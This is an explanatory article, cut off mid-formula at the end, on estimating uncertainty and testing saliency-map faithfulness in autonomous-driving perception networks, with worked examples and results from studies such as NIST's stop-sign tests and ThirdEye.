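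A similar split works for classes. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. With two classes, it is 0 when one class has probability 1 and 0.69 when both have 0.5. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal, 2018) uses mutual information, which is the entropy of the versions' averaged probabilities minus the average of their separate entropies. If ten versions all output 0.5 for "pedestrian", the mutual information is 0.69 − 0.69 = 0. If five output 1 and five output 0, the average is still 0.5, but the mutual information is 0.69 − 0 = 0.69. A single network's confidence score doesn't show this difference, and Michelmore and colleagues warn that it can be high for images far from the training data.

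### Four ways to get an estimate

Monte Carlo dropout gets several versions out of one network. Many networks train with dropout, which switches off a random share of their neurons at each training step so that the network doesn't depend too much on any of them. Engineers normally disable dropout after training. For Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, run the same image through the network T times with different neurons switched off, and use the mean of the outputs as the prediction. In the 2018 version by Michelmore and colleagues, the variance of a single output, such as a steering angle, is

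Var(y) ≈ 1/τ + (1/T) Σ ŷ_t² − ȳ²

where ŷ_t is the output of pass t and ȳ is the mean. The last two terms are the spread across passes. The noise term, 1/τ, depends on training settings and is the same for every image, so this version can't register that a foggy image is noisier than a clear one.

The method runs the network T times per frame instead of once. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) reports timings for a small steering network run without a graphics processor. Each image took 13.6 milliseconds with 32 passes and 46.9 with 128, while a camera recording 30 frames per second leaves 33 milliseconds per frame. If a network has no dropout layers, engineers also have to add them and retrain it.

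A deep ensemble consists of M separate networks, usually with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) explains, for models of a deforming bumper, that such networks reach different solutions and that their disagreement reflects what the training data does not determine. The prediction is the mean of the M outputs, and the uncertainty is their variance.

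An ensemble of M networks requires M training runs, M networks in memory and M passes per frame. Grewal and colleagues measured 2.5 milliseconds per image for five networks and 17.7 for 50. Their networks were small, at about 4.7 megabytes each, so an ensemble of full-size detectors would need far more computing.

Averaging is harder for detectors, because each pass produces its own list of boxes and the software must first work out which boxes belong to the same object. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of averaging on a camera-based detector with six dropout passes and with an ensemble of six networks. They grouped nearby boxes of the same class and discarded any box without a partner. Small objects standing close together, such as traffic cones, often ended up in one group. Mean average precision fell from 38.3% to 36.9% with dropout and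 to 33.2% with the ensemble. The discarding rule also removes a pedestrian detected by only one of the six networks, although an ensemble is supposed to reveal such disagreement.

A predicted-variance head avoids repeated passes. Engineers add an output for the variance next to each predicted quantity and train both with a loss such as

L = ½ [(x̂ − x)² e^(−u) + u]

where x is the true position, x̂ the predicted one and u the logarithm of the predicted variance. Suppose the position is off by 2 metres. If the network predicted a standard deviation of 1 metre, the loss is 2.0. It falls to 1.19 for a predicted standard deviation of 2 metres and rises again to 1.51 for 4 metres. The network therefore does best when the predicted spread matches its typical error on that kind of image.

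Having the network output a variance with each detection takes almost no extra computation, but the variance mainly captures noise. When an object is unfamiliar, the variance comes from a network that never learned about it, and nothing in training forces the variance to be large.

Conformal prediction can be added to any network and gives ranges with a stated chance of containing the true value. Engineers take n labelled examples that the network did not train on and calculate the error on each, such as the difference in metres between the predicted and true distance. They choose an acceptable failure rate α, sort the errors from smallest to largest, and pick the error q at position

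k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. For each new image, the software reports the predicted distance plus or minus q. With 99 examples and α = 0.1, k is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 2.5 metres, a van with a predicted distance of 30 metres gets a range of 27.5 to 32.5 metres.

The rule relies on exchangeability, which means the calibration examples and the new one are equally likely to have come in any order. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds even if the network is poor, though its ranges will be wider.

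Exchangeability is hard to ensure on the road. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) says that changes in weather, lighting and sensors can break it, and reports practical consequences when a detector trained on one driving dataset was applied to another. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) explains that engineers can restore the guarantee by reweighting the calibration examples if they know how much more common each kind of image has become. Reweighting this way is difficult for conditions nobody anticipated.

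The guarantee also holds only on average. If a tenth of the frames come from night driving, the ranges could contain the true distance in 60% of night frames and just over 93% of day frames, and still meet a 90% target. Engineers can calibrate separately for night, but when a condition has few examples, its ranges are too wide to be useful.

Conformal prediction still needs large amounts of data. For a failure rate of one in 10,000, it needs at least 9,999 calibration examples to produce a finite range. Hundreds of consecutive frames of the same van don't count as hundreds of separate examples. For a failure rate of one in 100 million, engineers would need about 100 million examples, which is the same problem with rare events that makes road testing take so long.

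| Method | Extra preparation | Extra work per frame | What it mainly captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | None if the network already has dropout | T passes instead of one | Lack of knowledge |
| Deep ensemble | M training runs instead of one | M passes instead of one | Lack of knowledge |
| Predicted-variance head | An extra output during training | Almost none | Noise |
| Conformal prediction | A labelled calibration set | Almost none | Total error, averaged over similar data |

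Engineers can combine these methods. An ensemble of networks with variance heads supplies both terms of the variance formula, and conformal prediction can then adjust the resulting ranges.

### Calibrating confidence scores

A confidence of 0.9 is only useful if about 90% of detections with that score are correct. To check this, researchers group detections by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its detections that are correct.

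| Confidence | Boxes | Correct boxes | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 60 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.50 | 40 | 18 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The detection expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of boxes in each bin:

D-ECE = Σ w_b |s_b − π_b|

Here w_b is the bin's share of all boxes, s_b is its average confidence, and π_b is the fraction of its boxes that are correct. In the example, the error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, or 11%.

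Engineers can reduce this error without retraining the detector. The network's final step turns a raw score z into a confidence between 0 and 1 using the function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Temperature scaling divides the raw score by a constant T, so the confidence becomes σ(z/T). A confidence of 0.90 corresponds to z = 2.2, and with T = 2 it drops to 0.75, which matches the first row. A confidence of 0.50 corresponds to z = 0, so changing T has no effect on it, and an error of 2% remains. Platt scaling uses σ(az + b) instead. With a = 0.59 and b = −0.20, it turns 0.90 into 0.75 and 0.50 into 0.45, which removes the error. In practice, engineers fit these constants on one set of labelled images and measure the error on another.

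Beemelmanns, Sharifi and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University achieved a similar improvement on real data in *Towards Trustworthy and Explainable AI for Perception Models* (2026). They reduced their detector's calibration error from 11.6% to 1.6% with temperature scaling and to 1.0% with Platt scaling. Mean average precision stayed at 0.703, as expected, because it depends only on how the boxes are ranked by confidence, and neither method changes that ranking.

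The detector used lidar as well as six cameras, so this isn't a camera-only result. The researchers fitted the constants on 30% of the validation scenes of nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and tested on the other 70%, which were recorded with the same sensors in the same cities. They also installed a lidar-only version with a variance head in a test car, where it processed each frame in 24.4 milliseconds on average.

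Well-calibrated scores can also be uninformative. In the example, 63 of the detector's 100 boxes were correct. If it had given every box a confidence of 0.63, its calibration error would be zero, but the scores wouldn't show which boxes to trust. And the calculation includes only boxes that the detector reported, so a detector could miss half the pedestrians in a city and still have a calibration error of zero.

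### Corrupted images and a new city

The constants for temperature and Platt scaling are fitted to particular images and may not suit others. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns and colleagues tested a camera-based detector on images like those used for calibration, then on images artificially corrupted with effects such as snow and changed brightness. Separately, they trained and calibrated it on scenes from Boston and tested it on scenes from Singapore. The best standard method they tested fits a step function for each class of object, mapping raw confidence to corrected confidence.

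| Test images | Calibration error without correction | Best standard method | Same method with density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the calibration images | 8.6% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Corrupted | 13.0% | 7.4% | 7.2% |
| Singapore after Boston | 10.1% | 5.1% | 3.6% |

The last column shows the researchers' own improvement. Their detector stores 256 numbers for each candidate object, and they modelled which combinations of these numbers were common among correct detections in the training data. When a new candidate's combination is rare among those detections, the method gives it a more cautious confidence estimate.

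This worked well for Singapore but made little difference for corrupted images, where the error was still more than twice as high as on ordinary ones. The more accurate density model also added 9 milliseconds. A simpler model took 0.6 milliseconds but only reduced the error on corrupted images from 7.45% to 7.43%. Even on ordinary images, dropout and ensembles had calibration errors of 9.5% and 9.1%, slightly higher than with no correction.

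The predicted ranges for an object's position were also less reliable on corrupted images. One measure of their error is the gap between the share of true positions that should fall inside a range and the share that do. Averaged over ranges of various widths, this gap rose from 1.7 percentage points on ordinary images to 3.8 on corrupted ones, and the density method reduced it only to 3.5.

### Five detectors and one stop sign

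Suppose a car with an ensemble of five detectors approaches a stop sign, and the detectors give it scores of 0.90, 0.85, 0.10, 0.80 and 0. The mean is 0.53 and the standard deviation is 0.39. Such a large spread is a useful warning that something is probably there and some detectors are missing it. If all five give a score of 0, the standard deviation is also 0, just as it would be if all five gave 0.95. The mean distinguishes these two cases, but it can't distinguish a sign that every detector missed from a road with no sign. A map might show that there should be a stop sign, but it can't show where pedestrians are.

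The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested such an ensemble in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*. The five detectors were YOLOv8, YOLOv9, two versions of DETR, and RT-DETR, all trained on the COCO image collection. The researchers set any score below 0.20 to zero. In the example, this would change the 0.10 to 0, the mean to 0.51 and the standard deviation to 0.42. They considered the car's approach safe if the mean score reached 0.75 while the car could still stop comfortably, and then stayed at 0.75 or higher.

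Most of the tests took place in the driving simulator CARLA, with a car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph. The first set combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun direction and sun height with four degrees of obstruction, for a total of 972 scenarios. The second set had 1,056 scenarios with more extreme weather and more kinds of interference, including trees, graffiti and signs with altered colours and textures. In the real-world tests that followed, a human driver drove a car towards a stop sign at 10 and 25 mph while another person stood partly in front of the sign.

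In clear weather with no obstructions, the mean score passed 0.75 well before the stopping distance, and the spread narrowed as the car approached. Detection also went well in many other scenarios. Fog and a low sun had the largest effects of the weather and light settings, and obstructions delayed detection further. The study highlights several failures.

| Conditions | Stopping distance | Mean score at that distance | Distance at which the mean finally passed 0.75 |
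|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated: clear, parked ambulance partly in front | 25.55 m | About 0 | 13.55 m |
| Simulated: rain at night, same ambulance | 25.55 m | About 0 | 12.55 m |
| Simulated: heavy rain, fog and dusk, tree partly in front | 25.55 m | 0.70 | About 8 m |
| Simulated: clear, altered sign | 25.55 m | 0.40 | About 8 m |
| Simulated: fog and low sun, altered sign | 25.55 m | 0.02 | 11 to 12 m |
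| Real car at 10 mph, person partly in front | 6 m | Above 0.75 | About 7 m |
| Real car at 25 mph, person partly in front | 19 m | 0.00 | About 13 m |

The spread was often wide during these failures, but not always early enough to help. With the parked ambulance in clear weather, it was wide from about 25 to 10 metres, so it widened only around the point where the car should already have started braking. The spread was less helpful with the altered sign in clear weather. At 35 metres, the mean score was about 0.65 and the spread was wide. Three metres later, the mean had dropped to 0.15 and the spread had narrowed, because most of the detectors now gave the same wrong answer.

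The real car at 10 mph had a different problem. The mean score was above 0.75 from 28 metres, then fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 metres and recovered at 7 metres. The spread widened sharply during the drop, so a monitor could have detected it, but a car that had begun to brake for the sign might have stopped braking.

At 25 mph, the mean score and the spread both stayed close to zero from 39 metres to the stopping distance of 19 metres. For the roughly 1.8 seconds the car takes to cover those 20 metres, all five detectors missed a partly visible sign. Because they agreed, an alarm triggered by disagreement would not have gone off. An alarm triggered by low scores could have caught the miss only by also going off on every empty road.

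The five detectors shared their training data and the camera image, which may explain why their mistakes overlapped more than expected given their different designs. Gottschalk and colleagues similarly found that separately trained networks tended to fail on the same examples. Training the detectors on different data might make shared misses rarer, but it can't restore information missing from the image.

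The NIST study shows that shared misses happen on a real road, but two real drives toward one kind of object are too few to establish how often. The detectors were general-purpose models, and a company's own detector, trained on far more driving images, might have found the sign sooner. CARLA's images are not photorealistic, and its weather is simplified.

### Predicting driving failures

Uncertainty could still be useful if it usually rises before a car gets into trouble. Researchers have tested this in closed-loop simulation, where the network's steering determines what the camera records next, so small errors can build up.

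In 2018, Michelmore and colleagues ran a steering network with 128 dropout passes per image. One version output a steering angle, and another chose among 200 small ranges of angles. The variance in the first version was only slightly better than guessing at identifying unsafe steering. Mutual information in the second version worked better. It predicted 73% of crashes three seconds ahead, but also flagged 28% of the moments that did not lead to a crash.

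A false alarm rate of about 28% is too high for ordinary driving. Suppose a car drove so badly that one moment in 1,000 came three seconds before a crash. Out of 100,000 moments, the alarm would catch 73 of the 100 dangerous ones, but it would also go off at about 28,000 of the others.

A year later, members of the same group used uncertainty to decide when a car should slow down or brake. In *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019) sampled many versions of a steering network and measured what share of them agreed closely with the chosen steering angle. If fewer than 70% agreed, the car slowed down, and if fewer than 60% agreed, it braked and asked the driver to take over. This check is useful when half the versions steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, since their average would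 send the car straight into it.

In an unfamiliar scene with a stationary vehicle ahead, the rule raised the estimated probability of staying safe from 0.00 to 0.90. In a familiar scene, the car remained safe without stopping unnecessarily. However, the researchers had chosen the thresholds after watching how uncertainty changed in simulated approaches to the obstacle, so the test doesn't show that the same thresholds would work for other hazards.

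The same study measured how safely three kinds of uncertainty-aware network drove around a roundabout without the stopping rule. All had trained only in clear weather at noon. Only the dropout network had a perfect score in those conditions, but its overall score fell to 0.87 when the researchers included other dry conditions and to 0.58 when they included rain. Estimating uncertainty doesn't make the driving more robust. Each score has a margin of error of 0.05, which, by the bound in the paper, takes 738 simulated drives to reach with 95% confidence.

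Grewal and colleagues ran a larger comparison in 2024. Their simulated cars left the track 265 times because of unfamiliar weather, darkness, or flaws the researchers had deliberately introduced into the steering network. For each method, the researchers recorded uncertainty during normal sunny driving and set an alarm threshold that normal driving should rarely exceed. The table gives averages over all test conditions for warnings one to three seconds before a failure. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of failures the method predicted.

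| Method | Statistical precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 32 passes | 37% | 92% |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 78% | 94% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 96% | 94% |
| Comparing the image with training images | 60% | 79% |

The ensembles gave good warnings, and even an ensemble of five small networks beat the older method in the last row. Recall for the five-network ensemble was 100% one second before a failure and 84% three seconds before. In moderately bad weather, its recall three seconds before a failure was only 70%. A car travelling at 30 mph in that simulator would need roughly three seconds to avoid leaving the track.

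Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, would be much lower on real roads because failures are much rarer there. The threshold for the ensembles was set so that about one in 1,000 stretches of normal driving would trigger a false alarm. If each stretch lasts one second, a false alarm would occur about every 17 minutes.

These failures also differed from missed objects because the networks had to keep a car in its lane, so every image had a steering output whose uncertainty could rise. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested a more recent design that generates many possible paths and measures how much they differ. A simple rule based on that uncertainty improved the driving score in CARLA by 1.7%, a much smaller gain than the early experiments might have suggested.

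### Objects without a box

A detector attaches a confidence score and a position variance to each box it produces, so a pedestrian who gets no box has no uncertainty estimate either. The tracker and planner receive the same list of objects they would if the pedestrian were not there, and more accurate uncertainty estimates for the other boxes don't change that.

Engineers can reduce the number of missed objects by lowering the confidence that a box needs to be reported. Conformal risk control, an extension of conformal prediction, chooses this threshold so that the expected share of missed objects stays below a limit α. For each threshold λ, engineers calculate the average share of objects missed per image, R(λ), over n calibration images. They then use the highest threshold for which

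(n × R(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 199 images and a limit of 5%, the detector may miss at most 4.5% of objects on the calibration images. Like the basic method's guarantee, this one holds on average and requires exchangeable data. Lowering the threshold also lets through more phantom objects and can't recover a pedestrian if the detector produced no box for them at any confidence.

*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews the methods and finds that many conformal guarantees for detectors apply only to objects the detector found. One alternative enlarges the reported boxes until they cover the missed objects, but this fails on images with no boxes to enlarge. In a study of railway signals, such images made the target unattainable for two of the three detectors.

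Occupancy networks avoid the problem by labelling the space around the car instead of starting from a list of objects. The network in *SUG-Occ* (2026) uses images from several cameras to label each small cell, or voxel, of a three-dimensional grid as either a type of object or free space. Its output can therefore include uncertainty even where it recognises no object. If it gives the cells ahead a 55% probability of being free instead of 99%, the car can slow down before the network has identified what is there.

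*OCCUQ* (2025) estimates uncertainty for each cell by checking how common the network's internal values were in training, much as *Query2Uncertainty* does for boxes. In a construction-site scene with traffic cones and rare signs, it showed high uncertainty around the unusual objects, while the methods it was compared with did not. This is encouraging, but one scene isn't enough to estimate how many unfamiliar objects the method would miss.

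Too much uncertainty can also be a problem. *FreeOcc* (2026) forecasts occupancy up to three seconds ahead and finds the highest uncertainty around moving objects and in distant cells. The uncertain regions grow as the forecast looks further ahead. A car that braked for every uncertain cell could hardly drive in traffic, so engineers still need a threshold that balances false alarms against misses. An occupancy network can also label cells containing a pedestrian as free with high confidence. If every network in an ensemble does this, the spread for those cells is close to zero, as it was for the stop sign.

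## Saliency maps and whether they show what a decision rests on

A saliency map is a heat map over an image that marks the pixels a network's output supposedly depends on. An uncertainty estimate doesn't show which part of the image the network relied on. Suppose a network recognises parked cars mainly by the kerb beside them. It could score well and be well calibrated on test images from one city, then miss cars on a road without kerbs. If the saliency map for a parked car highlighted the kerb, engineers could find the weakness before release.

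A saliency map shows what a decision rests on only if it is faithful, meaning that the highlighted pixels caused the output. Some maps look convincing without being faithful, and the likelihood of this depends partly on how the software makes them.

### Five ways to make a map

The simplest method measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. If S is the network's score for "van" and x is the image, the map is the gradient ∂S/∂x, which takes one forward and one backward pass through the network to compute. But when the network already detects the van with high confidence, a small change to any pixel may barely affect the score, even though covering the van would erase the detection. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes two refinements. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients as the image fades in from a blank one,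 and SmoothGrad averages the gradients of several noisy copies. Both need a backward pass for every version of the image.

Grad-CAM works with a late layer of the network, which has condensed the image into a coarse grid of features. It uses gradients to weight each feature by its influence on the score, adds up the weighted features and enlarges the result to the size of the image. It is about as fast as computing a plain gradient, but the map is blurry.

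Masking methods treat the network as a sealed box. They hide random parts of the image, run the network again and record what happens to the output. RISE does this for networks that classify whole images, and Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, extended it to detectors as D-RISE. To explain one detection t, D-RISE compares it with every box j that the detector proposes for a masked image:

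s(t, j) = IoU(t, j) × cos(P_t, P_j) × O_j

The first factor compares the positions of the boxes, the second compares their class probabilities, and O_j is the detector's score for whether box j contains any object. Each mask M_i is 1 where the image is visible and 0 where it is hidden, and its weight w_i is the highest s for masked image i. The saliency map is the sum Σ w_i M_i.

Suppose a mask leaves the back of a van visible, and the best matching box has an IoU of 0.8, a class similarity of 0.95 and an object score of 0.9. The mask's weight is the product of these values, 0.68. If another mask hides the back of the van and the values drop to 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2, its weight is only 0.06. After thousands of masks, the back of the van is bright in the saliency map because it was visible in most of the masks with high weights.

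D-RISE usually needs 5,000 masks. Petsiuk and colleagues report about 70 seconds per image for one detector and 170 for another, so the method suits analysis after a drive rather than live monitoring. It can analyse a missed pedestrian, because an engineer can supply the box that the detector should have drawn. But someone has to notice the miss first, and the map stays blank if the detector never proposes a box that overlaps the pedestrian.

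Many recent detectors are transformers, in which the network gathers information about each candidate object from patches of the image, in proportions called attention weights. The network calculates these weights anyway, so reading them out takes almost no extra computation. A high weight shows that a patch passed on a lot of information, but not that the information changed the output.

A counterfactual image is a slightly altered copy of the original that changes the output by a chosen amount. The software searches for the smallest such alteration, and the saliency map shows how much each pixel had to change. The search took 60 to 80 steps per image in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026).

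| Method | What the map measures | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Effect of tiny pixel changes | One backward pass |
| Grad-CAM | Influence of features in a late layer | Part of a backward pass |
| D-RISE | Effect of hiding random regions | About 5,000 detector runs, 70 to 170 seconds |
| Attention weights | How much information each patch passed on | Almost none |
| Counterfactual image | Smallest change that shifts the output | 60 to 80 search steps, about 1 second |

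### Early tests on steering networks

In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network … Steers a Car*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) at NVIDIA ran an early test of faithfulness on PilotNet, a network that steered a car using images from a front camera. They made saliency maps from the network's activations, the values it computes in each layer. They averaged the activations in each image-processing layer, then worked back from the last layer to the image, enlarging each map and multiplying it by the map of the layer before. The resulting maps looked sensible, highlighting lane markings, the lower edges of cars and, on a road without markings, the parked cars along its edge.

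Strong activations don't necessarily affect the steering, so the researchers tested whether the highlighted regions did. They divided each image into the highlighted regions, widened by 30 pixels, and the background. Then they shifted one part sideways, left the other in place and recorded how the steering output changed. Across 200 images, shifting the highlighted regions changed the median steering output almost as much as shifting the whole image. Shifting only the background had a much smaller effect.

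This is good evidence that PilotNet's steering depended mostly on the highlighted regions as a group. It doesn't show that each highlighted object mattered, and the median could be the same even if the background controlled the steering in a few images. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) describes a later version that outputs a path instead of a steering angle, so repeating the test on that version would mean comparing paths.

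In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, Kim and Canny (2017) trained a steering network with attention weights and grouped the high-attention pixels into regions. They then blacked out each region in turn and measured whether the steering prediction got worse. On two driving datasets, 62% and 58% of the regions had no real effect, so they removed those regions from the map. They explain that an attention network has to give weight to anything that might be important, such as bushes in places where road signs often stand, and a later part of the network then discards what is irrelevant.

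A person looking at the unfiltered map would therefore have been wrong about most of the highlighted regions. The filter can also remove regions that the decision depends on. If the left and right lane markings each provide enough information to steer by, blacking out either one changes little, so the filter may remove both.

### Randomising the network

If a saliency map reflects what a network has learned, it should change when the learned weights are replaced. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the maps. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map for a network with random weights as for the trained one. Its maps looked much like the output of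 an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines shapes without any training.

The researchers also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training examples but could not learn what a handwritten digit such as zero looks like. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit.

Integrated Gradients gave a more confusing result. After the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, the map still showed the shape of a bird and so still looked like an explanation. But a numerical comparison showed that whether each pixel counted for or against the answer no longer matched the original map.

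*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of the sanity check depends on the test images. If a picture contains one object on a plain background, the maps of a trained and a random network may both highlight it because there is little else to highlight. The study used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation then passed the check, highlighting the relevant object for the trained network and giving a visibly different map for the random one. Street scenes also contain many objects, so this version of the check may be more relevant to driving.

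The outcome also depends on the detector. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, tested four gradient-based methods on three detectors. With EfficientDet-D0, all four methods responded clearly to randomisation. With Faster R-CNN, guided backpropagation responded far less than Integrated Gradients, and its maps for the randomised detector showed a checkerboard pattern. One reason is that guided backpropagation discards negative gradients only at units called ReLUs. EfficientDet-D0 has none, so the method behaves like a plain gradient on that detector.

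Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that engineers should run the check for each combination of detector and method. They scored the maps by eye on only 15 detections, so their ranking of the detectors is tentative. Petsiuk and colleagues report that D-RISE also passed a randomisation check. Passing is weak evidence that a map is correct, though, because a map can depend on the network's weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

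### Removing the highlighted regions

Masking curves test whether the pixels a saliency map ranks as important affect the network's score. In a deletion test, researchers remove the highest-ranked pixels first and plot the score as more of the image disappears. If the map is faithful, the score drops quickly and the area under the curve is small. An insertion test starts without the image's content and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so the score rises quickly if the map is faithful.

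In *RISE* (2018), random masking beat Grad-CAM on both tests. This is partly expected because RISE builds its maps by masking the image, and the tests also mask it. The paper also warns against relying on another common test, which checks whether the brightest point of a map lies on the labelled object. A map can pass that test even if the network used something else.

Beemelmanns and colleagues ran masking tests on the detector whose confidence scores they had calibrated in *Towards Trustworthy and Explainable AI for Perception Models*. The detector divides its camera and lidar data into 56,400 patches, 24,000 of them from the cameras. Each of its six layers calculates eight sets of attention weights. The researchers averaged these 48 sets, then scored each patch by its highest average weight for any confidently detected object.

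They then removed a growing share of the data, replacing camera pixels with the image's average colour and deleting all lidar points in the chosen cells of an overhead grid. At each step they calculated the nuScenes benchmark's detection score, which was 0.729 on intact data. If removing data had no effect, the area under the curve of score against share removed would be about 73.

| How the researchers ranked regions | Area when removing the most important first (lower is better) | Area when removing the least important first (higher is better) |
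|---|---|---|
| At random | 52.2 | 52.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 17.3 | 60.5 |
| Attention, last layer only | 11.2 | 64.6 |
| Attention, averaged over layers | 12.2 | 65.7 |

Attention clearly identified regions that the detector needed. It also identified regions that the detector mostly did not need, since 65.7 is about 90% of the maximum. The comparison omits D-RISE because it would have taken too long to run with this many sensors.

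The result is weaker evidence about individual decisions. High-attention regions probably contain most of the vehicles and pedestrians, and no detector can find an object once its pixels and lidar points are removed. A map that marked every object would therefore also do well, even if the detector had relied on the kerb to find a particular car. A more precise test would remove only the kerb and check whether the detector still found that car.

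The researchers also removed camera and lidar data together, so the areas don't show how faithful the camera maps are on their own. Their test car displayed attention maps while driving, but it ran a lidar-only version, so those maps provide no evidence about camera maps either.

### What importance scores cannot establish

Some methods have a mathematical weakness that no test image would fix. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study methods that are complete and linear. In a complete method, the importance scores add up to the difference between the network's output for the image and its average output for a baseline, such as a black image. In a linear method, if the network only adds up separate contributions from its inputs, each input's score depends only on that input's contribution. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, both widely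 used, meet both conditions.

Suppose a network's score depends only on the brightness of one patch, which is 0 in the baseline and 1 in the actual image. In network A, the score rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the patch gets brighter. In network B, it rises from 0 to 1.5 at a brightness of 0.75 and then falls to 1. A complete method gives the patch an importance of 1 in both networks, because both scores increase by 1 overall. But if the patch became slightly brighter and the trends continued, A's score would rise and B's would fall.

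Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If a class of networks is flexible enough, no rule based on these importance scores can guarantee better than random guessing about whether an output would rise or fall, or whether it depends on a feature at all. This is a worst-case result, so the scores may still be informative for a particular network, but the researchers also found failures on average across eight standard datasets. The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients, which correctly describe the effect of a tiny change. The researchers recommend defining the exact question and running the network many times to answer it. In the example, engineers would brighten the patch step by step and watch the score.

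A correct map can also mislead. *Explainable AI needs formalization* discusses suppressor variables, which are inputs that have no statistical connection to the answer but help a network calculate it. Suppose one patch of an image contains light from a van plus glare, and another contains only the glare. A network can subtract the second patch from the first to isolate the van. The gradient is equally large for both patches, which is correct because both affect the output. But an engineer who sees the glare highlighted could conclude that the network mistakes glare for a van, when it is correcting for glare.

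Retraining a network can also change its saliency maps. *Signal or noise* compared networks that interpret heart traces and differed only in their random starting values. All were accurate, but the average correlation between their maps was only 0.52. If driving networks vary as much, conclusions that engineers draw from one version's maps may not hold for the next, even if its accuracy is the same.

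### Predicting failures from unusual maps

A runtime monitor can use a saliency map without anyone interpreting it. The map doesn't have to be faithful, as long as it looks different shortly before a driving failure.

Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019), in *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, trained a second network to predict PilotNet's steering error from its saliency maps. They counted an error of more than five degrees as unsafe. When the steering wheel was turned by less than 30 degrees, the second network caught 42% of unsafe errors using saliency maps and 18% using camera images. For wheel angles between 30 and 60 degrees, it caught 56% using saliency maps and 51% using camera images, and between 60 and 90 degrees it caught 68% with either input. The experiment was small, with 54,000 training images, and the researchers give no false alarm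 rate, so a monitor could have achieved the same percentages by raising many more alarms.

*ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) tested a similar idea in a driving simulator. Its monitor makes a SmoothGrad map from 20 noisy copies of each image and reduces the map to one number. The paper tested three options for that number: the map's average brightness, its change since the previous frame, and the error of a separate network trained to reconstruct maps from normal driving. The monitor raises an alarm if the highest value within one second exceeds a threshold, set so that about 5% of normal driving would trigger a false alarm.

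In the test, a simulated car left the track 349 times. About a third of these cases involved unfamiliar weather or light, and the rest involved networks the researchers had deliberately made faulty. The table gives results for the version based on changes between frames, averaged over warnings one to three seconds ahead. SelfOracle is an older monitor that checks only whether the camera image looks unfamiliar.

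| Cause of failure | ThirdEye: statistical precision | ThirdEye: recall | SelfOracle: statistical precision | SelfOracle: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe weather and darkness | 30% | 100% | 23% | 87% |
| Milder weather | 34% | 96% | 23% | 98% |
| Faulty network in sunny weather | 69% | 100% | 48% | 74% |

ThirdEye's recall exceeded SelfOracle's by the most when the driving network was faulty. Those cars drove in ordinary sunshine, so SelfOracle detected nothing unusual in their camera images until the car was already leaving the road. The saliency maps depended on the faulty network itself and changed earlier. Three seconds before a failure, ThirdEye still detected 98% of failures on average across the three groups.

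This version would give too many false alarms to be practical. If 5% of one-second periods trigger an alarm, a driver gets one about every 20 seconds in normal conditions. The ensemble of five networks that Grewal and colleagues tested had slightly lower recall (94%), but 78% precision with a much stricter threshold. The two studies used different sets of failures, but the comparison suggests that disagreement between networks may be the more useful warning.

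Both saliency experiments also used networks that only steer. If a detector misses a pedestrian, its saliency map might look like the map for an empty road, but neither experiment tested this.

### Comparing real and simulated scenes

Simulation can present rare dangers often, but the results carry over to real roads only if the network handles simulated images the same way as real ones. A car might pass a simulated test because its network relied on an artificial feature of the images. *Toward explainable, robust and fair AI in automated and autonomous vehicles* (Kriston, Hamon and colleagues, 2023) reports that experts at a European Commission workshop suggested explanations could help detect this.

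Safaei and colleagues compare the maps of real and synthetic scenes, using a measure they had introduced in an earlier conference paper. For a real image x, they search for an altered image x′ that minimises

(s(x′) − t)² + w × mean |x′ − x| + λ × TV(x′)

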